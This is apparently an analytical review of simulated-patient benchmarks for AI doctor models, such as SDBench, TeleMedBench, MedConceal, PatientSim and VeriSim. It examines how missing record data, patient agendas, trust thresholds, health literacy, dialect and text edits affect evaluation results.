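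Emory's human actors are told to **deny** any symptom their case doesn't mention. In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), a patient whose profile doesn't mention headaches must answer, "No, I don't have any headaches." The same prompt forbids the patient to assume anything that isn't in the profile, but the denial is itself an assumption. *MTDiag* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by counting every finding that isn't on the patient's list as negative. That is reasonable for artificial patients generated from a fixed list of symptoms, but riskier for patients based on hospital records, because a doctor may not have written the answer down.

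A simulated patient can mislead the doctor model about the diagnosis by denying a symptom that the record doesn't mention. Suppose, for illustration, that half of patients with a bleeding ulcer vomit blood, against one in ten with the rival diagnosis, and that the doctor model thinks the two equally likely. The man's record doesn't mention vomiting. If he answers "no" when asked about it, a doctor model that reasons correctly will multiply the odds of an ulcer by 0.5/0.9 and lower its probability from 50% to about 36%, although the record gives no basis for his answer.

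Test results have the same problem. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), the model that supplies results reports "normal readings" for any test missing from its data. If the man's blood count were missing, the doctor model would receive a normal result, which would be evidence against several days of bleeding.

**"I don't know"** should leave the probabilities unchanged, but it is often implausible, since a patient would know, for example, whether he vomited blood this morning. It can also be a clue, because if the patient answers clearly about his stomach and vaguely about everything else, the doctor model can infer that the case is about his stomach. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* has the patient express uncertainty in ordinary words, without mentioning records or case data. That makes the reply sound more natural but doesn't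 hide the pattern.

SAPS mixes the two policies by letting the patient either give a denial or express uncertainty when the record doesn't answer a question. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, gives its patients the same choice. The honesty test accepts both responses, but only "no" is evidence against a symptom, so two doctor models that ask the same question could get different evidence.

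ROUNDS-Bench uses a fixed phrase, "This test was not performed yet," when a test is missing from the record. This prevents invented results, but it also shows the doctor model which tests the real doctors didn't order. The doctor model is prompted to consider alternatives or move to a diagnosis after such a reply, so a gap in the record can influence the rest of the interview.

Microsoft researchers dealt with this problem by **inventing a consistent finding**. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark called SDBench. A gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini with the complete case file, takes the patient's place. It answers in clinical language and refuses vague questions. In pilot tests the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the file had no answer. Nori's team found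 that doctors and models could tell from this reply which lines of inquiry the original case hadn't followed, which discouraged them from pursuing reasonable alternatives. The gatekeeper now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't reveal that it is invented.

This removes the obvious clue but could introduce a subtler one, because the gatekeeper knows the final diagnosis and might invent results that point to it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, for leaks and other inappropriate content. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. A check for leaks doesn't show whether the invented results matched what the tests would have found.

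*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined that second question using real hospital records. Telling the simulators the diagnosis made their results at most 1.4 percentage points more diagnostic, and never more diagnostic than the real ones. But gatekeepers working from a prompt kept only a fraction of the diagnostic information in real results, so a doctor model that orders a sensible test may get an uninformative answer. The study didn't include o4-mini, the model SDBench uses as its gatekeeper, so that gatekeeper may do better.

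Invented facts also make doctor models harder to compare. If one model asks the man whether he has lost weight and another asks whether his clothes feel loose, the gatekeeper may invent different answers, and the two models are then diagnosing different patients. Saving each invented fact and reusing it in later runs would fix this.

In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the simulated patient says he doesn't know if he judges that a real person in his position might not. He invents a reply only when "I don't know" would be a clearly unreasonable answer, and he includes only the detail the question needs.

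The other option is to leave fewer gaps in the record. The clinicians who wrote the 333 encounters in *KlinikeBench* (2026) listed absent findings as well as present ones. *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took the scripts for its Chinese benchmark of 72 cases from a textbook for standardized patients. The scripts average 37 questions and answers per case, and the simulator retrieves its replies from them. Writing such material takes expert time, and no script anticipates every question. For the man with the ulcer, though, a few added lines on vomiting, alcohol, weight loss and blood-thinning drugs would cover many of the questions a competent doctor would ask next, and his denials would then match the record.

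## TeleMedBench: patients who raise their own concerns

The patients in MAQuE and SAPS speak only in answer to the doctor model, however complete the case record. A real patient like the man with the bleeding ulcer might also ask, "Can I keep taking ibuprofen for my knee?" He would be revealing fact 3 unprompted, and he would need a clear answer, because more ibuprofen could worsen the bleeding. He might say that the pain began yesterday and then remember that he had it last week, or refuse to go to hospital because he has to work tomorrow. Simulated patients who do none of this can't show whether a doctor model deals with objections or changes its advice when the facts change.

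*PIORS* (2024), a simulation of a hospital's outpatient reception, already let the patient choose among five actions: stating a need, giving information, changing the subject, asking a question and ending the conversation. The choice depended on a generated personality profile. TeleMedBench, which the Chinese technology company Ant Group published in November 2026, instead gives each patient a list of particular things to bring up. (Ant Group also runs a consumer health app.)

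### An agenda with triggers

Each patient in *TeleMedBench* has an ordered agenda. An item can be a question, a disclosure, a decision about proposed care, a correction or an image to share. Each item has a speaking style and a trigger, which is a condition written in plain language, such as "after the doctor explains the diagnosis".

The patient model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first answers whatever the doctor model has asked. It then raises the first unfinished item on its agenda if that item's trigger has occurred, in the current turn or earlier. It may start only one new topic per turn. A question stays open until the doctor model has properly answered it and the patient has responded to that answer, so "okay, thanks" doesn't close it. Some patients also have a "challenge", a persistent worry or obstacle that pauses the agenda until the doctor model resolves it. Near the end, the patient raises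 any remaining items even if their triggers never occurred, except for questions about a treatment that the doctor model never proposed.

The 996 cases come from four sources, and the agendas were made in three ways:

| Source | Cases | Agenda items per case | Origin of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 250 | 3.0 | Adapted from a similar Chinese consultation |
| *BMJ* | 67 | 3.1 | Adapted from a similar Chinese consultation |
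| MedEdPORTAL | 262 | 8.8 | Instructions for standardized patients |
| Chinese teleconsultations | 417 | 6.6 | What the real patient did |

The first three sources make up the 579 public cases. MedEdPORTAL is a journal of teaching materials, and its cases already tell an actor what to ask and when. The 417 teleconsultations are real and de-identified, and Ant Group is keeping them private. Journal case reports describe the illness but rarely the conversation, so for those cases a model searched the private consultations for the patient with the most similar symptoms and adapted that patient's behaviour. The medical facts still come from the case report.

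### One concern, from case report to conversation

One *BMJ* case is a 45-year-old man with a white patch on his tongue that has been growing for three months. Two months ago a dentist diagnosed it as leukoplakia, which occasionally becomes cancerous, and prescribed tretinoin ointment. The man used it irregularly and saw little benefit. The builders made an agenda from these facts and the behaviour of a matched Chinese patient. It probably included a question about whether to continue the ointment, to be asked after the doctor's first opinion.

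In the conversation printed in *TeleMedBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the doctor. In its first reply, it ordered a biopsy and a referral, and asked about bleeding, hardness and lumps in the neck, but not about earlier treatment. After its second reply, the patient brought up the dentist, the diagnosis and the ointment himself, and asked, "Do I still need to use it, or should we change what we're doing?"

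The doctor model told him to pause the ointment and asked whether anyone had taken a tissue sample. He replied, "Okay, I'll stop the tretinoin ointment for now," which was specific enough to confirm he would stop the ointment, and then disclosed that he had already had a biopsy. Its findings pointed to lichen planus, a chronic inflammation, so the doctor model changed its leading diagnosis and cancelled the new biopsy. If he had only answered questions, he might well have had an unnecessary second biopsy.

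His behaviour is more believable than his wording. Without the report in front of him, he recalls saw-toothed epithelial ridges, a band-like lymphocytic infiltrate and colloid bodies in the basal layer. Most patients would remember only that it wasn't cancer. He practically gives the doctor model the diagnosis, which makes this part of the interview easier than it would be with a real patient.

### Accuracy and agenda completion

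Three judge models rated 97.9% to 99.5% of the simulated patient's checkable replies as consistent with the record, and 98.3% to 99.3% of the applicable agenda items as completed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also played the patient, gave the highest ratings on both measures, but the other two judges were within two percentage points of it.

The accuracy figure leaves out anything the record doesn't mention, so an invented symptom can't lower it. Completion is high partly because the patient is designed to raise any leftover items before ending the conversation. Neither measure shows whether items came up at a natural moment. The Ant Group team says its checks don't establish that the patients behave realistically.

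### What the 23.4% measures

A doctor model passes a case only if it passes all three blocks of the evaluation. Clinical Decisions compares its final plan with physician-reviewed references on up to six points, such as diagnosis, tests, medicines and follow-up. Consultation Quality covers patients' concerns, contradictory advice and false medical statements. Tool Use checks whether the model placed the right orders, opened the relevant documents and wrote a correctly formatted clinical note. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall pass rate in the main comparison on the public cases, at 23.4%.

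That low figure mostly reflects poor clinical decisions rather than poor handling of patients. GPT-6 Astra passed Consultation Quality in 87.0% of cases and Tool Use in 87.9%, but Clinical Decisions in only 30.2%. If the three results were independent, it would pass all three in about 23.1% of cases (0.302 × 0.870 × 0.879), almost exactly its actual rate. On the same assumption, perfect tool use would raise that rate only to about 26%, while perfect clinical decisions would raise it to about 76%. Its weakest clinical areas were medicines, which it got right in 43% of the cases where they applied, and follow-up, at 52%.

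For other models, tool use is the main problem. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting passed Clinical Decisions in 41.7% of cases, well above GPT-6 Astra, and Consultation Quality in 78.2%. But it passed Tool Use in only 12.6%, so it scored 4.0% overall. Most of its tool failures came from the final note, which met the formatting rules in only 17% of cases. Without the Tool Use requirement, it would probably have scored about 33% and beaten GPT-6 Astra. For choosing a model to talk to patients, the three separate block scores are more useful than the overall score.

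The score for patients' concerns is also lenient. A doctor model fails only if it never addresses a concern, so a stock reply such as "go to the hospital" passes. Every model passed in 88% to 97% of cases, so the score barely distinguishes models by how well they respond to concerns.

A late disclosure can still affect Clinical Decisions, because a model that ignores it may choose the wrong plan. If Claude Opus 5.5 had kept its order for a second biopsy, the error would have been in the care plan, even though it began as a failure to listen. Running the same cases with the agendas switched off would show how much difficulty the patients' own contributions add, but the published experiments don't include this comparison.

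### Chinese behaviour in English-language cases

Each of the 317 journal cases combines a patient described in an English-language journal with the behaviour of someone who used a Chinese online service. Some of this behaviour should transfer well. A patient in Boston could easily raise the same concerns as one of the private patients, who asked after kidney cancer surgery whether postponing a scan could delay the discovery of a recurrence, then worried about radiation when the doctor model proposed more frequent scans.

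Other behaviour depends more on the setting. The private consultations have about five attachments each, mostly from people who already have test reports and want them explained. The *New England Journal* cases have none and tend to be complex or unusual. The match is based on symptoms and clinical presentation, so it may pair a patient whose diagnosis is still unclear with someone who wanted a second opinion on a scan. Patients' questions about cost or which specialist to see also depend on the health system.

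The adapted agendas are less than half as long as the real ones. Image sharing can't explain all of the difference, because the *BMJ* cases have images and their agendas are just as short. The adaptation probably drops behaviour that doesn't fit the new case. That would make the patients more plausible, but they would talk less than the people they were modelled on.

The prompts for judging tests, medicines, procedures and follow-up also give the judge model the role of a senior medical expert in China, even for cases from Boston or London. Medical practice differs between countries, so some scores may reflect Chinese practice.

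*TeleMedBench* acknowledges that the adapted agendas may not reflect how a real patient with the illness would order or phrase their concerns, but it doesn't test this. Comparing the public and private results doesn't help, because the two sets differ in language, source and images. A better test would be to have clinicians in Britain or the United States write agendas for a sample of the journal cases and see whether the doctor models' scores change.

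### Concerns the doctor model has to draw out

Because TeleMedBench patients eventually raise almost everything on their agendas, an abrupt doctor model gets nearly as much information as a considerate one. Some real patients keep a fear or a money problem to themselves unless the doctor makes it easy to mention. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has 300 cases built around such concerns, taken from conversations on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions. The hidden concerns are misconceptions, fears, communication barriers and financial problems. The doctor model is given the patient's chart but not the concerns.

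After each of the doctor's turns, a language model scores it on ten features, including emotional responsiveness, room for the patient to elaborate and an invitation to share worries. A formula combines these scores with the overlap between the doctor's words and the hidden concern to give a probability, p, that the turn would draw the concern out. The simulator then updates its running evidence, E:

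E(new) = αE(old) + (1 − α)p

The concern opens when E crosses a high threshold once or stays above a lower one for several turns in a row. The benchmark's settings include an α of 0.65 and a reveal threshold of 0.20. Suppose the man with the ulcer is secretly afraid of cancer and E starts at zero. If the doctor model asks, "What worries you most about this?" and p is 0.5, E rises to 0.175, which is below the reveal threshold. A second question of the same quality raises E to 0.289, and he says what he fears. One question would be enough only if p were at least 0.57. Asking about the benchmark's categories by name, as in "Do you have any financial concerns or misconceptions?", has no effect on that turn.

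In the first task, 159 clinicians and five models tried to uncover the concerns. The clinicians drew out 56% of them in about eight turns. With the same number of turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew out 52% and GPT-5.2 only 25%. In 54% of all cases, GPT-5.2 correctly named at least one concern even though the simulator had recorded none as revealed. Han and colleagues attribute this to guessing. But their matching rule is supposed to credit a concern only if the patient has stated it, so either the judge model applied the rule loosely or the patient sometimes stated a concern that the simulator still counted as hidden.

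In the second task, the doctor had to uncover the main concern, deal with it and guide the patient towards a recommended plan. Clinicians dealt with the concern in 43% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model over eight turns, did so in 29%. Doctor-R1 matched the clinicians when it had 20 turns, but it succeeded with different patients. In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, 89% of Doctor-R1's turns gave reassurance or instructions and fewer than 1% asked about concerns. One of these patients had injured a knee on a remote island. The clinician learned that travel and cost were the obstacles and suggested telehealth, while Doctor-R1 kept recommending an orthopaedic assessment. Across all conversations, the judge model rated Doctor-R1 as empathetic far more often than the clinicians. Stronger models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence about the best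 current models.

The success rates depend heavily on how guarded the simulated patient is. When Han's team raised the reveal threshold from 0.20 to 0.25, Doctor-R1's success over eight turns fell from 15.0% to 2.3%. No data from real patients show which threshold is right. The team fitted the formula to labels from a language model, and the concerns come from people who had already described them to strangers online. A human annotator who didn't know the simulator's decisions agreed well with them (κ of 0.75), but that shows only that the simulator follows its criteria for a good question.

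Clinicians who spoke English natively drew out 69% of the concerns and the others 50%, although the two groups did about equally well on the second task. Native speakers may be better at putting patients at ease in English, or the scoring model may rate their phrasing higher. Either way, a doctor model that writes fluent English could gain an advantage that has little to do with its clinical skill.

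### Willingness that depends on trust

In simulators of psychiatric patients, disclosure depends on the patient's relationship with the clinician as well as on the question. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, each hidden fact has an opening condition and a trust threshold, and the patient reveals it only when both are met. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, falls when the clinician is dismissive and otherwise stays the same. The model that writes the replies doesn't receive a fact until it opens. The system, which is for training human psychiatrists, is still in development and has no published results.

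*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on simulated therapy clients with depression or anxiety. The client's trust in the therapist runs from 1.0 to 4.0 and starts at 2.5. After each exchange it can rise or fall by 0.25 or 0.5, depending partly on the client's profile. Someone anxious about rejection, for example, loses trust easily. A client needs little trust to mention trouble getting out of bed, but much more to share a painful childhood memory. If a memory requires a trust level of 4.0, reaching it would take at least three very good exchanges or six moderately good ones, and a test session has only 15 turns. If the therapist approaches a sensitive memory too early, the client may change the subject, go quiet or push back.

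Raters with a background in psychology judged the conversations without knowing which system had produced them. When Sabour's team removed the trust thresholds, the raters' average score fell from 4.15 to 3.32 out of 5 for realism and from 4.15 to 3.22 for the pace of disclosure. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, scored the pace almost the same, at 4.42 before and 4.33 after. It also gave higher scores to a version without the step that works out the client's emotional reaction before each reply, while the human raters gave that version lower scores. Tuning the simulator to GPT-5.4's scores would therefore have made the clients less realistic to the human raters.

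All the clients in that experiment talked to the same therapist model, so Sabour and colleagues couldn't show whether trust thresholds change which AI therapist scores best, or whether a therapist model that earns a simulated client's trust would also earn a real client's.

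## Changing the patient's wording: health literacy, dialect and typing errors

Linguistic variation, unlike agendas and trust, is not meant to change which facts a patient reveals, but it can still lose some. Asked about medicines, the man with the bleeding ulcer might say "ibuprofen, every day", "them Advil, every day" or "just a pill for my knee". Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so the second answer gives a doctor the same information as the first. The third gives less, because the pill could be paracetamol, which is much less likely to cause an ulcer. A doctor model that does worse with the third answer may have understood it but lacked the name of the drug.

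### An antidepressant adviser and its patients

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI decision aid for choosing antidepressants. The aid interviews a patient with major depression about the illness, past antidepressants, current medicines and procedures, then estimates which drugs are likely to work. It bases its estimates on the records of 58,446 people with depression in All of Us, a national US research programme. A drug counted as working if the person took it for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another, which is only a rough sign of recovery.

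Each simulated patient combines three profiles. The **medical profile** is a composite built from All of Us statistics. It starts with an age and a sex, then adds diagnoses, medicines and procedures from the 500 features that best predict response to an antidepressant. To add a feature v, the algorithm compares it with every feature s already in the profile, using a risk ratio:

RR(s, v) = P(response | s and v) / P(response | s)

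If 40% of people with s respond to the drug and 60% of people with both s and v do, the ratio is 1.5. The algorithm accepts v if every ratio is above 0.67 and no higher than 7. It then adds three to five features from outside the 500 for variety. The 60 finished profiles average about eight features, compared with 99 in a typical All of Us record. Shawon's team says the screening keeps the profiles clinically coherent, but the ratio compares rates of drug response, so it doesn't measure how often two conditions occur in the same person.

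The **linguistic profile** sets how the patient talks. Three of the five profiles represent limited, functional and proficient health literacy, which is the ability to understand and use health information. The other two imitate the speech of people with depression (short, flat, self-critical) and illness anxiety disorder (long, worried, seeking reassurance). The **behavioural profile** makes the patient cooperative, distracted or hostile.

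GPT-4.1 plays the patient. For each question it picks the relevant facts from a numbered list, rewords each one in the patient's style and combines them into a reply. A program removes the fact numbers before the reply reaches the decision aid, which also runs on GPT-4.1.

All 60 patients used each of the five styles while cooperating, and each of the three behaviours while speaking with functional literacy. A third set of 150 conversations combined styles and behaviours. These sets overlap, so the total is 500.

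### How retrieval changed with health literacy

The decision aid turns what the patient says into standard medical concepts. A search step lists the closest entries in its vocabulary, a language model picks one, and only that entry affects the recommendation. Across all patients, the right concept came first 65.9% of the time and was among the top 20 candidates 80.2% of the time. It came first much less often when patients had limited health literacy. The table gives the results by literacy level, with the patients' speech measured in cooperative conversations.

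| Health literacy | School grade level of replies | Medical-term density | Concepts expressed | Right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3.6 | 4.3 | 863 | 47.6% |
| Functional | 7.6 | 9.8 | 952 | 69.6% |
| Proficient | 11.9 | 11.7 | 981 | 81.9% |

The recommendations' F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed recommendations, also fell from 0.73 for cooperative patients with proficient literacy to 0.48 for those with limited literacy. The right concept came first 62.0% of the time in the depression style and 63.7% in the illness anxiety style.

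Shawon's team checked whether the simulated patients had expressed their facts correctly. Two annotators, a registered nurse and a psychology graduate, labelled 1,786 medical concepts in 100 conversations and agreed with a κ of 0.73. Almost all of the simulator's statements are accurate, so even careless annotators could often agree. The team had therefore planted 292 subtle errors among the concepts, such as "prehypertension" for hypertension, and on those the annotators' κ was only 0.30. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human labels at 0.78 overall and 0.24 on the planted errors. It rated 96.6% of 8,210 concepts as accurate, but its low agreement on the planted errors means it could have missed many subtle ones.

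The annotators' standard for accuracy is a bigger problem. The labelling rules accept "happy pills" for Prozac. That is reasonable for an annotator who can see Prozac in the record, but the decision aid has to work out which antidepressant the patient means. In the paper's examples, a patient with limited literacy takes a "morning pill" for the nerves, and a proficient one takes 20 milligrams of fluoxetine, the generic name for Prozac. Shawon and colleagues present such patients as describing the same clinical reality, but only the second names the drug. The patients with limited literacy also expressed 12% fewer concepts than the proficient ones.

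The 34-point gap therefore combines facts that the decision aid misinterpreted with facts that the patient never clearly stated. Both lead to worse advice for users with limited literacy, but developers need to tell them apart because they require different fixes. The aid needs a better search step if it doesn't recognise everyday words for a drug, but if the patient hasn't named the drug, the aid needs to ask what is written on the box.

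Behaviour also affected how closely the simulated patients kept to their records. The judge model classed 10.0% of the concepts distracted patients expressed as missing from their records, against 0.4% for cooperative patients with the same literacy. No real patients took part, so the study can't show how often people with limited literacy talk like the simulated ones.

### PatientSim separates language from memory

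"Low health literacy" can mean several things. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain discharge instructions, it mostly means poor understanding: the patient misreads dosing intervals and pretends to understand. In the All of Us simulator, it mostly affects how the patient talks. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, varies phrasing style and signs of low literacy independently, so researchers can see which of them leads models to leave out useful information.

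*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) splits the patient's character in a similar way. The team built 170 patients from emergency-department and hospital records in the MIMIC databases. Each patient has a 24-item profile and one of five conditions: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, bowel obstruction or stroke. The team chose these conditions partly because a doctor can tell them apart by talking to the patient, without test results.

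A patient's persona has four axes:

- **Personality:** neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose.
- **Language proficiency:** basic, intermediate or advanced.
- **Recall of medical history:** high or low.
- **Confusion:** normal or highly confused.

Six personalities, three levels of language proficiency and two levels of recall give 36 combinations. The 37th is a highly confused patient with a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall. Kyung's team fixed those three traits because confusion would otherwise be hard to tell apart from poor language or poor memory.

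The language levels come from the Common European Framework, which schools use to grade learners of foreign languages. A patient at the basic level has a small vocabulary and simple grammar but can still remember every detail of the illness. Researchers can therefore vary a patient's language while keeping memory the same, which the All of Us literacy levels don't allow.

Four general practitioners each held 27 conversations with the simulator, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B. They rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average for personality, language, recall, confusion, realism and usefulness for teaching. They read the persona description beforehand, so the rating shows that the model played its assigned character recognisably, but not that people with basic English talk this way in an emergency department.

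About 39% of the simulator's informative sentences contained something that wasn't in the patient's record. Clinicians rated the plausibility of these additions 3.91 out of 4. But if the simulator invents different details for basic and advanced speakers, a comparison between them no longer tests language alone. Kyung's experiments scored the simulated patient, not the doctor, so they don't show which personas lead doctor models to the wrong diagnosis.

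### Editing a message and watching the advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used a simpler method that needs no simulated patient. They changed how existing patient messages were written and checked whether the models' advice changed. After removing cases where gender mattered medically, they had 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 posts from Reddit's r/AskDocs.

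They made nine versions of each message. They used Llama 3 8B to swap the patient's gender, remove signs of gender, or make the tone more uncertain or more colourful and dramatic. They used simple text rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to change the text to all lowercase or all capitals. Four models answered each message three times. Another program extracted three yes-or-no decisions from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should have a test or referral.

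A model can give different advice when it is given the same message twice. Gourabathina's team therefore measured how often the advice changed after an edit and subtracted how often it changed when the models answered the original message again. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, for six of the nine edits.

| Edit | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
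| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Adding extra spaces removes no facts, so a 6.4-point effect on self-care advice is good evidence that formatting alone can change what a model recommends. The tone edits are harder to interpret, because "I think I might have had some chest pain" is weaker evidence of heart trouble than "I had chest pain", and a careful doctor might respond to it differently. The two largest effects on self-care advice came from edits that could have changed the medical content.

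On average, the edits made models about four percentage points more likely to switch wrongly to telling patients to manage at home. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so other answers must have improved. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The team also edited 1,333 CRAFT-MD cases, leaving out the two tone edits. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average when models interviewed a simulated patient, and by 7.5 when they read the whole case at once. The paper says that conversation amplifies the problem, but the two drops are almost the same.

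The four models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now well behind the best current models. In MedDialBench, vague or incoherent speech did little harm to newer models' performance, although personas drawn from real chats have changed triage advice. The effect sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to today's best systems, but the editing method would work just as well for testing those systems.

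### Telling lost facts from misread ones

Doctors can check whether an edit changed a message's medical content. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians judge original and edited cases, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case, and kept only the cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. On these, four kinds of edit to gender and tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 3.5. Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, but MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3.

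The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but that was almost guaranteed by keeping only the cases where their advice stayed the same. The models' loss of accuracy is more informative because it shows them changing their advice when most doctors wouldn't. However, a doctor can give the same yes-or-no answer to two messages that differ in some medical detail. In the earlier of the two studies, edits tended to make models recommend less care, while in the later one they made models recommend more unnecessary care. The evidence that edits change models' advice is therefore stronger than the evidence for the direction of the change.

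Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tried to keep the facts fixed from the start. They had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work worries, and a patient who talks about family, tradition and illness in metaphors. A second model checked that every original fact survived. Three physicians then read 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts. Even so, all 12 open models tested were less accurate with the patients' voices, by 9.6 points on average.

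For example, the clinical version of one dementia case reports no hallucinations, and the metaphorical patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most of the models got the clinical version right, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for hallucinations, when they read the patient's version. They apparently misread the patient's denial.

By accident, 84 of the retellings about money and work contained the entire original case, word for word. The models still lost 6.8 points on these, which missing facts can't explain. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details, and the team had generated them at a setting that makes output more random. Singh and colleagues therefore don't claim that voice alone caused the loss.

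Three accuracy figures for the same cases would separate the two causes more directly. Researchers could measure a model's accuracy when it reads the original record, when it reads the patient's words, and when it reads a clinical summary that a careful person has written from the patient's words alone. Then:

loss from missing facts = accuracy on the record − accuracy on the summary

loss from misreading = accuracy on the summary − accuracy on the patient's words

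If the three accuracies were 80%, 72% and 60%, eight points of the loss would come from facts that the patient's words no longer contain, and twelve from the model's failure to understand the facts that remain.

Singh's team came close to this design by having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite. Among the 11 models that could do this, accuracy on the patients' voices rose from 54.7% to 58.6%, compared with 64.5% for the clinical voice before any rewriting. Most of the 3.9-point gain probably reflects facts the models had misread, although some came from showing them the original exam question again. The remaining 5.9-point gap is hard to explain because the rewrites kept only 81% to 84% of the facts in the patients' accounts and invented others. About a third gave an exact age that the patient hadn't stated. Having a person write the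 summaries would make it easier to separate misreading from other causes.

Rewriting a patient's message can also change which diagnoses a model suggests. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) turned real patients' questions into neutral medical descriptions. The models' lists of possible diagnoses became shorter and more plausible, but included fewer of the most likely and most dangerous conditions. Either the rewriting removed useful clues or the models are less thorough when a message sounds clinical.

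In an interview, the doctor model can ask about details that the patient left out or described vaguely. For each fact the model fails to obtain, a test could record whether the patient stated it clearly, stated it vaguely or never mentioned it. If a patient says "just a pill for my knee" and the model doesn't ask for the pill's name, the mistake is in the questioning. Testing an AI clinician this way is fairer than measuring its accuracy on a single vague message, because real doctors also have to ask for missing details.

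### Dialect and caricature

Dialect is a good test of a model's understanding because dialect speakers can express everything that speakers of the standard language can. If accuracy falls when the facts stay the same, the model is the cause. But it is hard to produce a dialect convincingly.

Lee, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 play patients who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They listed 37 AAVE features, such as "he be walkin" for a habitual action and several negatives for one negation. Each model answered six routine questions about each of six medical cases, using four kinds of prompt. The plain prompt produced no AAVE features. The other three asked the model to speak the way many African Americans do, to use the listed features, or to do both.

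| Features across 36 answers | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech of African Americans | 300 | 414 |
| Listed features | 249 | 495 |
| Both | 354 | 578 |

Lee's team treated a higher count of dialect features as better. This is risky because the team didn't compare the answers with recordings of real speakers, so a caricature with a feature in every phrase would score highest. There were signs of stereotyping, as merely mentioning African Americans made both models use more spellings such as "feelin'" than the list of features did (68 against 32 for GPT-4, and 245 against 200 for Llama 3.3). The models also called the doctor "doc" 167 times, although the word wasn't on the list. The study had no doctor model, so it doesn't show whether dialect affects diagnosis.

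In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested search, the step where the antidepressant adviser often failed. They automatically added features of African American Language (a newer name for the dialect) to 4,999 health questions in mainstream American English, then had six search systems look for the doctor's answer to each question among 112,165 answers. A system scored 1 when the right answer came first, 1/2 when it came second, 1/3 when it came third and so on. The dialect features lowered every system's average score by 0.02 to 0.05.

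Some of the rewritten questions are implausible. One begins, "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", which looks more like a generation error than dialect. Tang and colleagues say such questions probably make the effect of dialect look larger than it is, so they also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had labelled as African American Language with a similar number in mainstream English. The gaps between the real questions were mostly larger, from 0.03 to 0.09, but the two groups also asked about different things. Each comparison has a flaw that the other lacks, so together they are reasonable evidence that dialect itself makes search worse. The size of the effect is less certain, and it can't be subtracted from the All of Us gap because the two studies scored search differently.

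Researchers can check every sentence when the wording is limited. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a model to translate prompts literally into AAVE, with instructions not to add, remove or rephrase anything. The 14,440 prompts were combinations of 546 translated parts, so the researchers could review every part. Researchers can't check replies in advance if the simulated patient makes them up during the interview. Speakers of the dialect could instead write several answers for each fact in the record, and the simulator could choose among them. They could also point out answers that sound like stereotypes, which would score well on a count of dialect features.

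## VeriSim: adding confusion without changing the medical facts

A simulated patient that makes up its wording during the interview can also make up symptoms. The risk grows when its instructions call for confusion, because a language model may then muddle the medical history as well as the sentences. Suppose the man with the bleeding ulcer is told to act forgetful and says, "My chest's been tight too, since I don't know when." His record doesn't mention his chest. If the doctor model then diagnoses a heart problem, it loses the mark, although it reasoned sensibly from a false report. *MedDialBench* (2026) scripts such inventions to test how doctor models handle them, but an accidental one makes the score wrong.

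Mansouri and colleagues at George Mason University built VeriSim to keep simulated patients' confusion while removing medical facts they invent. It checks each patient reply against the case record before the doctor model receives it.

### Six kinds of noise

VeriSim has six kinds of noise, each with five levels. A patient at level 0 gives exact dates, correct medical terms and direct answers. At level 4, a patient may be panicking or unable to put events in order. The table gives examples from levels 1 and 3.

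| Kind of noise | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Unsure of a date by a day or two | Mixes up the order of events or merges separate episodes |
| Health literacy | Mostly accurate, with a few medical terms | Very basic words, vague about where it hurts |
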